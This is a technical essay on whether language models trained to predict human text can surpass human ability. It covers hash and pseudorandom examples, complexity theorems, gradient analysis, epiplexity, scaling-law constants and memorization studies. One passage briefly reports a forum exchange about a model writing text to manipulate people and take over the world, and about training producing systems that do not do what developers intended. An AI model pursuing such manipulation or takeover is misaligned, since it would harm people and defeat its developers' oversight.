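Better evidence for superhuman training would come from text that is hard but learnable. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer such an example on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes a model that has read only texts from before 1601 and must predict the positions of Mars in the journal of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe wrote down what he saw but never found the laws behind it, which Johannes Kepler later worked out from his data. Another page, *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, uses a medical report that is about to give a patient's ammonia level. The doctor only had to read the test result, but the model has to predict it. The model gives "elevated" 70% and "normal" 20%. The report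 says "normal", so the model's loss is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 if the word had been "elevated".

| Text to predict | How the writer got it | Does more ability lower the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| A coin flip | Looked at the coin | No |
| The random input after its hash | Chose it first, then hashed it | Only with infeasible computing power, except near the end |
| The next position of Mars | Looked at the sky | Yes, a little at a time |
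| A patient's ammonia level | Read the test result | Yes, as far as the earlier text contains clues |

A model predicting the position of Mars can start by guessing that the planet will be close to where it was yesterday, then learn roughly when it reverses direction, and then refine the timing. Each step lowers the loss, so training could plausibly take the model beyond what the writer knew, but this doesn't show that it will. *If Anyone Builds It* treats whether it will as a separate question, and a note on the page mentions studies of language models that were trained on orbits and failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

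*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that training on a fixed collection of web text brings a model ever closer to the distribution of that text, which contains no superintelligent behaviour. Even a model that had worked out how to make advanced AI safe wouldn't continue "The solution to alignment is:" with the answer, because a web page containing those words almost certainly doesn't give it. A good predictor of human text will indeed mostly write like a human, but this limits what the model writes more than what it can work out, as with the actress who plays someone less capable than herself. The distribution also includes the recorded positions of Mars, and predicting them well requires knowing more than Brahe did.

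Recent AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, but this doesn't settle the matter, because developers now also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of for matching a text. A later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post had already said that, for this reason, the question about models trained purely on human text was academic.

Yudkowsky's post doesn't claim that GPTs contain an inner optimizer, and the hash example gives no reason to think they do. Log loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns, not on how it computes them. A predictor with unlimited power could find the input by trying every candidate, by looking it up in an enormous table, or by using some mathematical shortcut without searching. A realistic model has no use for a search on most of the line because it couldn't finish one. Even a model that did search for preimages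 might do so only as a step in predicting text. One sceptic in the thread argued that a text designed to manipulate people and take over the world would count as a prediction error, since none of the human sources would have written it. The reply was that this assumes training produces a system that does what its developers intended.

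## Proofs that producing text can be easy where predicting it is hard

The argument that skill at prediction is not limited to the human level needs text that is easy to write and hard to predict. The page of hashes is such a text, because its writer picks a random x, computes f(x), and prints f(x) before x. Cryptographers can prove that a feasible predictor does worse when f(x) comes first than when x does. How much worse depends on what they assume about f.

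### The same two strings in two orders

Suppose a line contains a random 128-bit input followed by its SHA-256 hash. Every predictor loses 128 bits on the input, because it is random, but a predictor that can run SHA-256 loses nothing on the hash.

If the hash comes first, a predictor with unlimited computing power still loses only 128 bits in total. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, but only about 2¹²⁸ of them are hashes of 128-bit inputs. The predictor can compute which ones, so it loses 128 bits on the hash and nothing on the input. In general, the total entropy doesn't depend on which part comes first.

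A feasible predictor has no known way to tell the hashes of 128-bit inputs from other 256-bit strings, so it loses 256 bits on the hash and then another 128 on the input.

| Predictor | Input first | Hash first |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power | 128 + 0 = 128 bits | 128 + 0 = 128 bits |
| Feasible | 128 + 0 = 128 bits | 256 + 128 = 384 bits |

Half of the 256 extra bits come from the predictor's failure to recognize a hash, and half from its failure to invert it. Both figures are based on the best public attacks on SHA-256 rather than on a theorem.

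### Pseudorandom strings and next-bit prediction

Like a hash, the output of a *pseudorandom generator* is hard to recognize. The generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. Any polynomial-time test accepts its outputs and truly random strings with probabilities that differ only negligibly, so no feasible test can tell them apart.

A string can fail such a test by being predictable. A string is *next-bit unpredictable* if no feasible predictor, given its first bits, can guess the next one with probability more than negligibly above 1/2. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that next-bit unpredictable strings are exactly the pseudorandom ones.

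A good predictor can easily be turned into a test that tells a program's output from random strings, by running it along the string and counting how often it is right. A test can also be turned into a predictor. Suppose a test accepts 60% of a program's 1,000-bit outputs but only 50% of random strings. Consider mixed strings whose first i bits come from the program and whose other bits are random. As i goes from 0 to 1,000, the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60%, so at least one of the thousand steps raises it by 0.01 percentage points or more. To predict the bit at that step, the predictor takes the real bits before it, adds a random guess, fills the remaining places with random bits, and runs the test. It keeps the guess if the test accepts and flips it otherwise. This predictor is right at least 50.01% of the time. Its advantage over guessing is tiny but not negligible in the technical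 sense, because it shrinks only in inverse proportion to the length of the string.

In *Characterizing Pseudoentropy and Simplifying Pseudorandom Generator Constructions*, Vadhan and Zheng (2011) point out that the equivalence also holds for tokens from a larger vocabulary. A feasible predictor's loss on a pseudorandom hexadecimal character is the full four bits.

Pseudorandom generators exist if one-way functions do. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved this by building a generator from an arbitrary one-way function. The result is surprising because a one-way function can reveal most of its input in its output. However, early versions of the construction needed a seed of roughly n⁸ bits for a function on n bits. Vadhan and Zheng reduced this to roughly n³, which is still about two million bits when n is 128.

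### An excess as long as the seed

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) uses a pseudorandom generator to prove a lower bound on the loss of next-token predictors. The generator g doubles the length of its seed, and the text is g(x) followed by x, where x is a random seed of n bits. This text has n bits of entropy. If one-way functions exist, then every efficient next-token predictor has a loss at least (1 − ε)n bits above that entropy, for any fixed ε > 0 and all sufficiently large n.

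The proof uses the predictor as a test. Multiplying its next-token probabilities gives the probability it assigns to the first 2n bits. These probabilities sum to at most 1 over all strings, so at most one string in 1,024 can have a probability of 2¹⁰/2²ⁿ or higher, which corresponds to a total log loss of 2n − 10 bits or less. If a noticeably larger fraction of g's outputs had a loss that low, the predictor could be used to distinguish them from random strings, which no feasible algorithm can do. So the predictor's loss is more than 2n − 10 bits on nearly all of g's outputs, although their true entropy is only n bits.

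All of this excess arises before the predictor reaches the seed. It corresponds to the 128 extra bits on the SHA-256 hash, not to the 128 on the input. The theorem doesn't count any further loss on x.

The same text is easy to compress. A compressor can store only x, which takes exactly n bits, and g(x) can be recomputed from it later. This matters because researchers often treat language modeling and compression as the same thing. Mazor and colleagues show that the two are equivalent, to within two bits, if the compressor preserves alphabetical order. In that order, all texts that begin with the same prefix are next to each other. If their codes are in the same order, a binary search can find where this group begins and ends, and the size of the group gives the probability of the prefix. Storing only x does not preserve the order of the texts, so this method fails.

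### What one-wayness alone guarantees

If we assume only that f is one-way, a predictor's loss is easiest to derive when f is a *one-way permutation*, a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings onto themselves without sending any two to the same output. Finzi and colleagues compare predicting x and then f(x) with predicting f(x) and then x. Both x and f(x) are uniformly random, so a predictor loses about n bits on whichever comes first. A feasible predictor can compute f(x) from x, so it loses almost nothing on f(x) when x comes first. Any difference between the two orders must therefore come from predicting x after f(x).

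Suppose a predictor that has read f(x) gives the correct x probability φ. One sample from the predictor then inverts f with probability φ. Because f is one-way, the average of φ over all x must be negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every c. The average loss is at least log₂(1/average φ) bits, so a predictor whose samples were right one time in a million would lose at least about 20 bits on average. As n grows, the average loss must eventually exceed c log₂ n for every c.

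By the rules of probability, the chance of x times the chance of f(x) given x equals the chance of f(x) times the chance of x given f(x). Finzi and colleagues prove that if an efficient model predicts in both directions and fits the easy one, from x to f(x), it must violate this identity for at least one x. The two sides then differ by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

Vadhan and Zheng prove that for every one-way function f, not only permutations, the text f(x), x has a *next-bit pseudoentropy* of at least n + log₂ n bits. This is the highest total entropy the bits can have when each is replaced with a possibly more random one that no feasible test can tell from the original, given the bits before it. If a feasible predictor had noticeably lower loss on the real bits than on the replacements, its loss would serve as such a test. Any feasible predictor's average loss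 on the text must therefore be about n + log₂ n bits or more.

Their proof also starts from the inverter. A program that reads f(x) and draws a candidate for x must have a loss at least log₂ n bits higher than the true probabilities would, because with a smaller excess it would find preimages too often. This also holds when the program draws the n bits of x one at a time, so the excess averages at least (log₂ n)/n per bit. The difficult step is showing that, for a single bit, an excess that no feasible program can avoid is equivalent to the same amount of extra pseudoentropy.

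The equivalence does not hold if x is treated as a single unit, because anyone can check a complete x by computing f(x), and a replacement would fail this check unless it was a real preimage. The extra pseudoentropy exists only for an observer who receives x in small pieces, as a language model does.

For n = 128, log₂ n is 7, so the formula gives 135 bits, compared with 384 for SHA-256. The theorem applies to large n and gives no bound at exactly 128, but the comparison shows the scale. The guarantee is weak because it has to hold even for functions like the one that hides only about 400 of its million input bits, where a predictor can copy the rest. It is also weak because one-wayness limits only how often an inverter succeeds, and even a success rate of one in a million adds 20 bits to the loss. The figure for SHA-256 rests on two much stronger assumptions, that its hashes look random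 and that every part of the input stays hidden.

Still, a few bits of excess are enough to build a pseudorandom generator. Vadhan and Zheng write many copies of the pair (f(x), x) in rows and shift each row by a random amount, so that the excess spreads evenly over the columns. They then hash each column to a shorter string, and the resulting output is pseudorandom.

### Prediction in a world without one-way functions

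All these theorems assume that one-way functions exist, and they need some such assumption. Impagliazzo and Levin showed around 1990 that without one-way functions, general prediction would be feasible for text that an efficient program can produce.

The program can be treated as a function that turns coin flips into text. Given the beginning of a text, a predictor could invert this function by finding coin flips that would have produced that beginning. It could then run the program on those flips and record the next token. Repeating this with many sets of flips, drawn uniformly at random from all that fit, would give an estimate of the next token's probability.

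Mazor and colleagues use a related result to prove a converse to their theorem. Without one-way functions, any efficient compressor for efficiently produced text, whether or not it preserves alphabetical order, could be turned into a predictor that is almost as good. (They assume something slightly stronger, that no function is hard to invert even at infinitely many input lengths.) So text that is easy to produce but infeasible to predict exists only if one-way functions do.

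### Generators, evaluators and next-token predictors

In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (1994), Michael Kearns and colleagues distinguished two ways of learning a distribution. A learner can produce a generator or an *evaluator*, which takes a complete string and gives its probability. They found a case where learning a generator is feasible but learning an evaluator isn't. Moni Naor found the reverse case in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (1996).

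A next-token predictor has to do more than an evaluator. On the page of hashes, a complete line is easy to evaluate: its probability is 2⁻¹²⁸ if the input matches the hash, and zero if it doesn't. But the probability of an unfinished line is the total for all its possible completions, and there may be far too many to add up. The difference shows in some simple variants of the page:

| Text | Writing it | Evaluating a complete string | Predicting each token |
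|---|---|---|---|
| A random input, then its hash | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible |
| The hash, then the input | Feasible | Feasible | Infeasible |
| Only the hash | Feasible | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| The input behind a hash chosen by someone else | Infeasible | Feasible | Infeasible |

The last row is a simple illustration of Naor's direction, though not his own example.

No row combines feasible prediction with infeasible writing, and none could, because drawing tokens from a predictor's probabilities generates text. A thousand-token text takes only a thousand predictions and a thousand random draws. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) makes the same point in terms of complexity theory. Efficient next-bit probabilities always give an efficient way to sample, but the converse fails if one-way functions exist, because a text consisting of f(x) followed by x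 can be sampled efficiently while its next-bit probabilities can't be computed efficiently.

A predictor can also start from any prefix, which the writer of the page can't do. Given somebody else's hash, a perfect next-token predictor would write out the matching input, and so invert the function. For next-token models, then, being able to predict text implies being able to write it, but the converse doesn't hold.

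*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Chu-Cheng Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the next-token probabilities of a text are infeasible to compute, a language model that does a polynomial amount of work per token can't match them, however long it trains and on however much data. A model could avoid this limit by first choosing hidden variables, as the writer chooses x, but the probability it assigns to a given text would then be hard to compute. It could also score complete strings instead of predicting each token, but it would then have no efficient way to generate text.

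As Fortnow notes, a model's weights could store a secret key that makes a function easy to invert, so a good predictor may exist even where training cannot feasibly find it.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a theorem that seems to conflict with these results. It concerns recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. If the next-token loss is lowered far enough, no small checker that looks at only k tokens at a time can tell the network's continuations from real text. But a small checker can multiply two primes or run a hash, which raises the question of whether the trained network can factor numbers.

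The proof lowers the loss by making every continuation that fails a check less likely, which improves the network if the checker catches its mistakes. Computing the new probability of a single token then requires a sum over all possible continuations of k tokens, and there are 2¹²⁸ of these for 32 hexadecimal characters. The size of the network in the theorem grows only polynomially with k, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially, so it allows a brute-force search. Cao and Vempala give prime factors as an example of text that language models will fail to complete once the numbers are large enough.

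### Reading ordinary text backwards

With unlimited computing power, one could predict a text exactly as well backwards as forwards. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess letters in both directions. They found guessing backwards much harder but scored only slightly worse.

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with neural networks. They trained pairs of identical models on the same web text, one to predict the next token and the other the previous one. Their main models were small by current standards, with 405 million weights and a context of 256 tokens. In English, the forward model's final loss was 4.15 bits per token and the backward model's was 4.19, a difference of 0.76%. In French, the difference was 2.65%.

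The gap favored the forward model in every language Papadopoulos and colleagues tried, and it grew with the length of the context. It mostly disappeared in very small models, and with 4.9 million weights the backward model was slightly better in English. The tokenizer had been built from forward text, so they tested whether it caused the gap by building a new one from reversed text, and the gap remained.

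Nobody knows for certain why ordinary language has a preferred direction. One proposed explanation is that people can more easily learn and teach a language in which the step from earlier to later words is simple, and that reversing a simple step usually gives a more complicated one. *LEDOM* (2025) presents a later backward model, which also learned more slowly than the matching forward model and ended with a higher loss. Its proposed explanation is that the words before a token carry more information about it, on average, than the words after it. This can be true only of the information that a limited predictor manages to use, because the actual entropies add up to the entropy of the whole text in both directions.

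### Primes, cellular automata and chess

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a case with a known answer. They trained one model on 100 million lines, each giving two primes below 100,000 and then their product, and another model on the same lines in reverse. The table shows their results converted to bits.

| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible, primes first | 13.0 | 12.5 | 0 | about 25 |
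| Trained model, primes first | 13.0 | 12.5 | 6.6 | about 32 |
| Best possible, product first | 0 | 0 | 25.4 | about 25 |
| Trained model, product first | 0.03 | 12.1 | 31.1 | about 43 |

The forward model recognized primes almost perfectly but learned to multiply them only imperfectly. The backward model had the same two difficulties as a predictor that sees the hash first. It lost almost six extra bits on the product because it couldn't tell which numbers have two prime factors of this size. Reading the product then gave it less than one bit of information about the larger prime. Once it also had that prime, it could find the other by division.

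The paper attributes most of the gap to the difficulty of factoring. But numbers this small are easy to factor, since a short program can try all 9,592 primes below 100,000 in an instant. The experiment shows that training didn't find a method that fits into the model's computation for each token, which is a much weaker limit than the one in the theorems.

The same caution applies to an experiment by Finzi and colleagues with *rule 30*, which updates a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. They joined the ends of the row into a ring and applied the rule eight times. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, learned to predict the final row from the first as well as possible. When it had to predict the first row from the final one, it fell short of the best possible prediction at every row length they report.

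They describe rule 30 as a function that people believe to be one-way, but eight steps of it are easy to undo when the whole final row is visible. Each cell's new value is

new = left XOR (cell OR right)

where XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Anyone who guesses two neighboring cells of the old row can use this formula to find the cell to their left, then the next one, and so on around the ring. There are only four guesses to try per step, so eight steps leave at most 4⁸ = 65,536 possible first rows. The model's failure again shows what training found, not what a feasible algorithm could do.

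The order in which a model writes its output can affect how easily it learns, even when the task doesn't require inverting a function. *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025) tests six tasks in which each answer depends on the previous answer and one new input. Transformers learned all six much more easily when they wrote the answers in order. A model that has to write the last answer first must compute the entire chain before writing its first token. But some changes of order have little effect. *Discrete Diffusion Playground* (2026) describes models that learn the positions of points in a plane, written as bits. Reversing and interleaving the bits slowed learning slightly at first, but the models then largely caught up.

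*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) calls the hash example well-known folklore, but unsatisfying because hashes are rare in training data. The paper studies models that learn to fill in missing tokens in any order, and constructs less artificial kinds of data for which many of these orders are provably hard.

Chess games are a more natural example. Finzi and colleagues trained models of up to 160 million weights on games from the website Lichess. Some models saw the moves before the final position, and others saw them after it. Working out the final position from the moves only requires updating the board after each move. To predict the moves from the final position, a model has to infer how the game might have reached that position, which many different games could have produced. With little computing power, the two orders had about the same loss, but with more, the models that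 saw the position first had a higher loss.

The models trained on the harder order had also learned more structure, by a measure that Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity. The researchers then gave both kinds of model 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. Both did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the models trained on the harder order were considerably more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

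## What an unpredictable token adds to the loss and to the gradient

The theorems set a minimum loss for any feasible predictor on text such as the page of hashes. The usual reply to Yudkowsky's example relies on this minimum being the same for every model. If no feasible model can beat chance on a token, a skilled model and an unskilled one have the same loss in bits on it, and training on the token makes neither more capable.

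### Two ways to predict a line that begins with a hash

When a line gives a hash before its random input, the best feasible prediction assigns probability 1/16 to every symbol at each of the hash's 64 positions, for a total loss of 256 bits. A model that can prove theorems can therefore do no better on the hash than a three-line program that always assigns 1/16 to every symbol.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post used text of this kind to argue against thinking of a language model as a simulator that imitates one coherent writer at a time. A simulator could write such a line as easily as a GAN's generator can, by choosing the input internally first, and every line it wrote would pass the check. The commenter argued that training would remove this behaviour even from a model that already had it.

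The reason is that training scores the model on text that someone else wrote. Suppose the model has internally picked an input whose hash begins with "b", so it gives "b" a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other fifteen symbols. The hash in the text begins with "b" one time in sixteen, and the loss is then 0.15 bits. The other fifteen times, the loss is log₂ 150, or 7.2 bits. The average loss is about 6.8 bits, compared with 4 bits for a model that gives every symbol a probability of 1/16.

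Picking more inputs doesn't help. With a million secret inputs, the model's predictions for the first few characters are close to uniform. After five characters, only about one of the million hashes still matches what the model has read. That hash's input is almost certainly not the real one, because there are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so the model does best to ignore its list from then on.

Averaging the secret picker's predictions over all 2¹²⁸ possible picks would give a loss of only 128 bits per line, but that sum is infeasible, so training scores the predictions that follow from one particular pick. As a result, a model whose lines always pass the check gets a higher log loss than one that prints 64 random characters followed by an unrelated string, which practically never passes.

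### How much a rare correct guess saves

Another commenter objected that raising the chance of a correct hash from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ must still help. The first commenter replied that a policy with such a low success rate would do worse than one that gives each character its base rate. Calculating the reduction in loss shows that both are right.

Suppose a model can guess the whole hash correctly with probability d. Its best use of the guess is to give that string a probability of about d and spread the rest evenly over all strings. When the guess is right, the loss is log₂(1/d) bits instead of 256. When it is wrong, the loss is higher than 256 by about 1.44d bits. The average saving is therefore

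d × (256 − log₂(1/d)) − 1.44d ≈ d × (256 − log₂(1/d))

For d = 10⁻¹⁰, log₂(1/d) is about 33, so the average saving is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ bits per line, or one bit per 45 million lines. The saving would come as about 223 bits on roughly one line in ten billion, and a training run with a billion such lines would have only a 10% chance of containing one where the saving occurs. Giving the guess too high a probability, such as 1%, would add 0.0145 bits to the loss on almost every line, about 650,000 times the average saving.

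The calculation changes when people choose the inputs. If every line contains the hash of one of 1,000 popular passwords, a model that has learned their hashes has a loss of about 10 bits on the hash and none on the password. The second commenter suggested that a model might learn a strategy on such easy lines and extend it to harder ones. This is possible up to a point, but each extra bit of uncertainty about the input doubles the number of candidates the model has to hash.

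### Why the average update is negligible

Training changes the weights after every batch, even if the loss isn't falling, so a constant loss doesn't show that the model learns nothing from the token. To show that, we have to examine the weight update itself.

A model finishes its computation with a score s_k for every token k in its vocabulary. It turns these scores into probabilities p_k by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Differentiating the log loss with respect to one score gives p_k − a_k, where a_k is 1 if k is the token that came and 0 otherwise. (This is for natural logarithms. For bits, multiply by 1.44.) The chain rule then gives the slope of the loss with respect to a weight w:

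∂loss/∂w = Σ_k (p_k − a_k) × r_k

Here r_k is ∂s_k/∂w, the rate at which the score of token k changes with w. It depends on the context and the current weights but not on the next token, and computing it takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for the prediction.

If the model gives each hexadecimal symbol a probability of 1/16 and the next character is truly random, then p_k − a_k is −15/16 one time in sixteen and +1/16 the other fifteen times, whatever the value of r_k. Its average is therefore zero, and so is the average of (p_k − a_k) × r_k.

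If the character is only pseudorandom given the context, this average could differ from zero, but it is negligible for every weight as long as r_k stays within fixed bounds. Otherwise, anyone could compute r_k from the context, compare it with the character, and tell real hash characters from random ones better than chance, which no feasible test can do.

A single update is still not zero, because each hash pushes the weights slightly in some direction and these pushes cancel out only on average. The typical size of the averaged push shrinks with the square root of the number of hash characters, so a batch with 10,000 of them has about a hundredth of the noise of a single character. Unpredictable text therefore does some harm by taking up computing time and adding noise to the updates from the rest of the text.

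The derivation also assumes that the model already predicts evenly, but a model has to learn to do this. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured this learning by training adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose other weights stay fixed, on random token sequences. The lowest possible average loss on these sequences was 704 bits. One pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, started with a loss of 1,068 bits on a new random sequence. After an adapter had trained on the largest set of sequences, this fell to about 840 bits, although the adapter hadn't stored any of them. It had learned which tokens occurred and roughly how often. A model can learn in the same way that the next 64 characters will be hexadecimal, but after that it can learn nothing more from the remaining 256 bits of loss.

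A negligible average gradient doesn't prove that a target is infeasible, because the gradient can also be close to zero for rules that are easy to compute, such as the parity of a hidden set of bits.

### A simple part and a remainder that looks random

The average of a feasible quantity times the error of a prediction also appears in a theorem about targets of any complexity. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved this *regularity lemma* in 2009, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*. Let g(c) be the probability that the next bit is 1 after the context c. If the context fixes the bit, g(c) is 0 or 1. Choose a tolerance ε and a collection of tests, each of which reads a context and returns a number between 0 and 1. Then there is a function h such that, for every test f in the collection,

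|average of f(c) × (g(c) − h(c))| ≤ ε

and one can build h from a number of tests that grows only in proportion to 1/ε². This splits g into a simple part, h, and a remainder, g − h, that has almost no correlation with any of the tests.

One way to prove the lemma is to build h by repeated correction, starting with h = 1/2 for every context. If some test f has an average above ε, the correction adds ε × f to h. If the average is below −ε, it subtracts ε × f. Each correction reduces the average squared difference between g and h by at least ε². That difference is at most 1/4 at the start, so the process stops after at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, which is 2,500 for ε = 0.01. Gradient descent similarly changes a prediction wherever the error correlates with something feasible to compute. For the first bit of a hash, no feasible test leads to a correction, so the simple part stays at 1/2 and the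 remainder contains the entire target.

A stronger version came out of research on fairness, where the goal is predictions that are accurate within every group of people and not just overall. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, explain that one can divide the contexts into about 1/ε groups so that, within each group of reasonable size, the tests can't distinguish the target from flips of a coin with a fixed bias. For example, one group might contain all the contexts where the next bit comes from a hash, with a bias of 1/2, and another might contain weather reports after three days of rain, with a 70% chance of more rain. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) extends the lemma to targets of several bits, such as tokens.

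The lemma holds for every kind of text, so it doesn't determine how much of a given text is unpredictable. The remainder is the whole target for a hash, but presumably only a small part of the target for the position of Mars. The remainder also depends on the tests. Trevisan and colleagues show that h can't in general be simpler than the tests it has to satisfy, so a slightly larger test may find a pattern in the remainder. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, prove that some simple part always works even against tests polynomially larger than itself, but only if one ignores differences below some fixed size. A larger language model may therefore predict part of what looked random to a smaller one. Nobody knows of a realistic model size at which this would happen for SHA-256.

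The lemma doesn't guarantee that training will find the simple part, either. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that learning h from examples can be infeasible even if g is easy to compute.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues turn the division into two quantities that one can estimate for real data. Let X be a whole dataset, and consider programs that can both produce samples and evaluate probabilities within a time limit T. For each program P, add its length in bits to its average log loss on the data:

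|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

Let P* be the program with the smallest total. Its log loss is the *time-bounded entropy* of the data, which measures what stays unpredictable within the time limit. Its length is the *epiplexity*, which measures how much structure is worth learning to predict the rest. Fair coin flips have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign probability 1/2 to every flip. A string that only repeats "01" has little of either.

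Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom data has the same profile as coin flips. Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a seed of k bits into n bits, and ε is the largest advantage that any polynomial-time test has in telling its output from random strings. For polynomial time limits, the output's time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε bits and at most n + c, where c is a constant. Its epiplexity is at most about c + nε. The second bound follows from the first because the short program for coin flips achieves a total of n + c bits for program length plus time-bounded entropy. If the entropy makes up almost all of that total, the program's length can add very little.

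When a generator expands a 128-bit seed into a million bits, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, although its ordinary entropy is at most 128 bits.

To estimate epiplexity, the researchers train a model and measure the area under its loss curve above the final loss. If the loss falls a long way over a long time, the model has learned a lot of structure. A flat curve gives an estimate of zero. They tested this on rule 30 and two similar rules for updating a row of cells, known as *cellular automata*. They gave a language model a random row of 64 cells and trained it to predict the row after 48 updates. For rule 15, which only produces simple periodic patterns, the loss fell quickly and then leveled off. For rule 54, which produces patterns that move and collide, the loss kept falling as training went on. For rule 30, the loss didn't fall at all.

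Rule 30 behaved like a hash in this experiment, but it isn't one. A short program can apply 48 updates to 64 cells in about 3,000 simple steps. The model failed because it had to produce the final row without writing down any intermediate steps. Finzi and colleagues also let a model write out intermediate rows for rule 54. With little computing power, this model did worse than one that predicted the final row directly, but above a certain amount it suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the rule step by step. A flat loss curve may therefore mean only that the model needs more computation, or a different way of using it.

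The same method suggests that most of the information in ordinary data is unpredictable, at least for small models. Finzi and colleagues trained models of up to 160 million weights on web text, chess games and small images. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three. Web text had the most epiplexity, while more than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable to the models.

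### The constant in scaling laws

If every text contains a part that no feasible model can predict, the loss should level off as models grow. Researchers who plan large training runs describe the loss with *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to many smaller runs. The best known, from the 2022 work on DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink to zero and leave E, which researchers call the irreducible loss.

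The constant E in a fitted scaling law can be higher than the entropy of text. A model's loss is always the entropy plus a penalty for wrong probabilities, and that penalty needn't shrink to zero as models grow. On lines that consist of a hash and its random input, the entropy is 128 bits, but realistic models would level off at 384, so a scaling law fitted to them would give an E three times too high. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies E with the lowest loss that any predictor could have, which is the entropy. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats a model's loss only as an upper bound on the entropy, with equality if the data is unlimited and the models are capable enough.

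E is also extrapolated, not measured directly, and its value depends heavily on the assumed formula. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models on computer code in 117 configurations, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion weights and 2 to 128 billion tokens. Fitting the Chinchilla formula to the results gave E = 0.2193. Fitting Farseer, a more flexible formula whose exponents change with model size, gave a loss in the limit of 0.0000008. Farseer fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% instead of 1.03%, and also predicted larger runs better. In one of them the actual loss was 0.2538, while Farseer had predicted 0.2535 and Chinchilla 0.2623.

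Luo and colleagues argue that a limit near zero may be realistic, because almost every long passage in a finite collection occurs only once and so has only one possible next token in that collection. This accurately describes what a model could memorize, but it doesn't apply to the new code they tested on. A new program may contain a freshly generated password, which no amount of training on old programs makes predictable.

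The simpler formula does seem to require a constant. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted it to six models from the Pythia series with and without one. Leaving the constant out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and increased the squared error almost tenfold. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which fits a constant of 0.607 for text, warns that such constants are sensitive to the choice of runs and formula, and that reading them as entropy requires assuming that the models' remaining errors would disappear with scale.

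Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) give one of the most recent estimates in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They fitted a shared constant to 28 groups of models from five families, all tested on web pages collected in August 2026 so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. The best fit was 0.46 bits per byte, with a range from 0.38 to 0.51, but they capped the range at 0.48 because an existing model had already reached that loss. They call the uncertainty about this constant the most important limitation of their results. For educational web text with at most 512 bytes of context, they used a working value of 0.59.

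Such estimates are far too rough to show how much of the loss comes from hashes. If one byte in 10,000 on the web belonged to a hash, at 4 bits each, hashes would add 0.0004 bits per byte to the constant. The range from 0.38 to 0.48 spans about 250 times that amount. The constant also includes loss from real chance events, infeasible targets and patterns that current models haven't learned.

### Random strings that a model has seen before

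The gradient derivation assumed a new line, so the model's weights were independent of the next token. This no longer holds on the second pass through the same text, because the first update has already made the correct characters slightly more likely after this particular hash. Later updates increase their probability further. After enough repetitions, the model can reproduce the line, although its loss on new lines is still 4 bits per character.

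Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random text to measure how much a model can store. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token had 11 bits of entropy and each sequence had 704. Since there is no pattern to learn, any loss below 704 bits per sequence must come from memorization. They trained small GPT-style models from scratch, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million weights, for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each. They trained each model on datasets of different sizes, added up the reductions below 704 bits across each dataset, and took the largest total as the model's capacity.

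The models stored small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the amount stored stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 random sequences. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision went unused.

These figures are lower bounds, because the models might store more with longer training. When the dataset had 8 million sequences, each appeared about 256 times during training, and one model stored only a little over half as much as it did from smaller datasets. Other set-ups give lower figures. The adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* stored about 2 bits per weight, and models that learned random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) stored about 0.78. Memorizing a short text can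 take very few trainable parameters. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), a pretrained GPT-2 with only 1,000 trainable parameters memorized random orderings of bytes in fewer than 1,000 passes.

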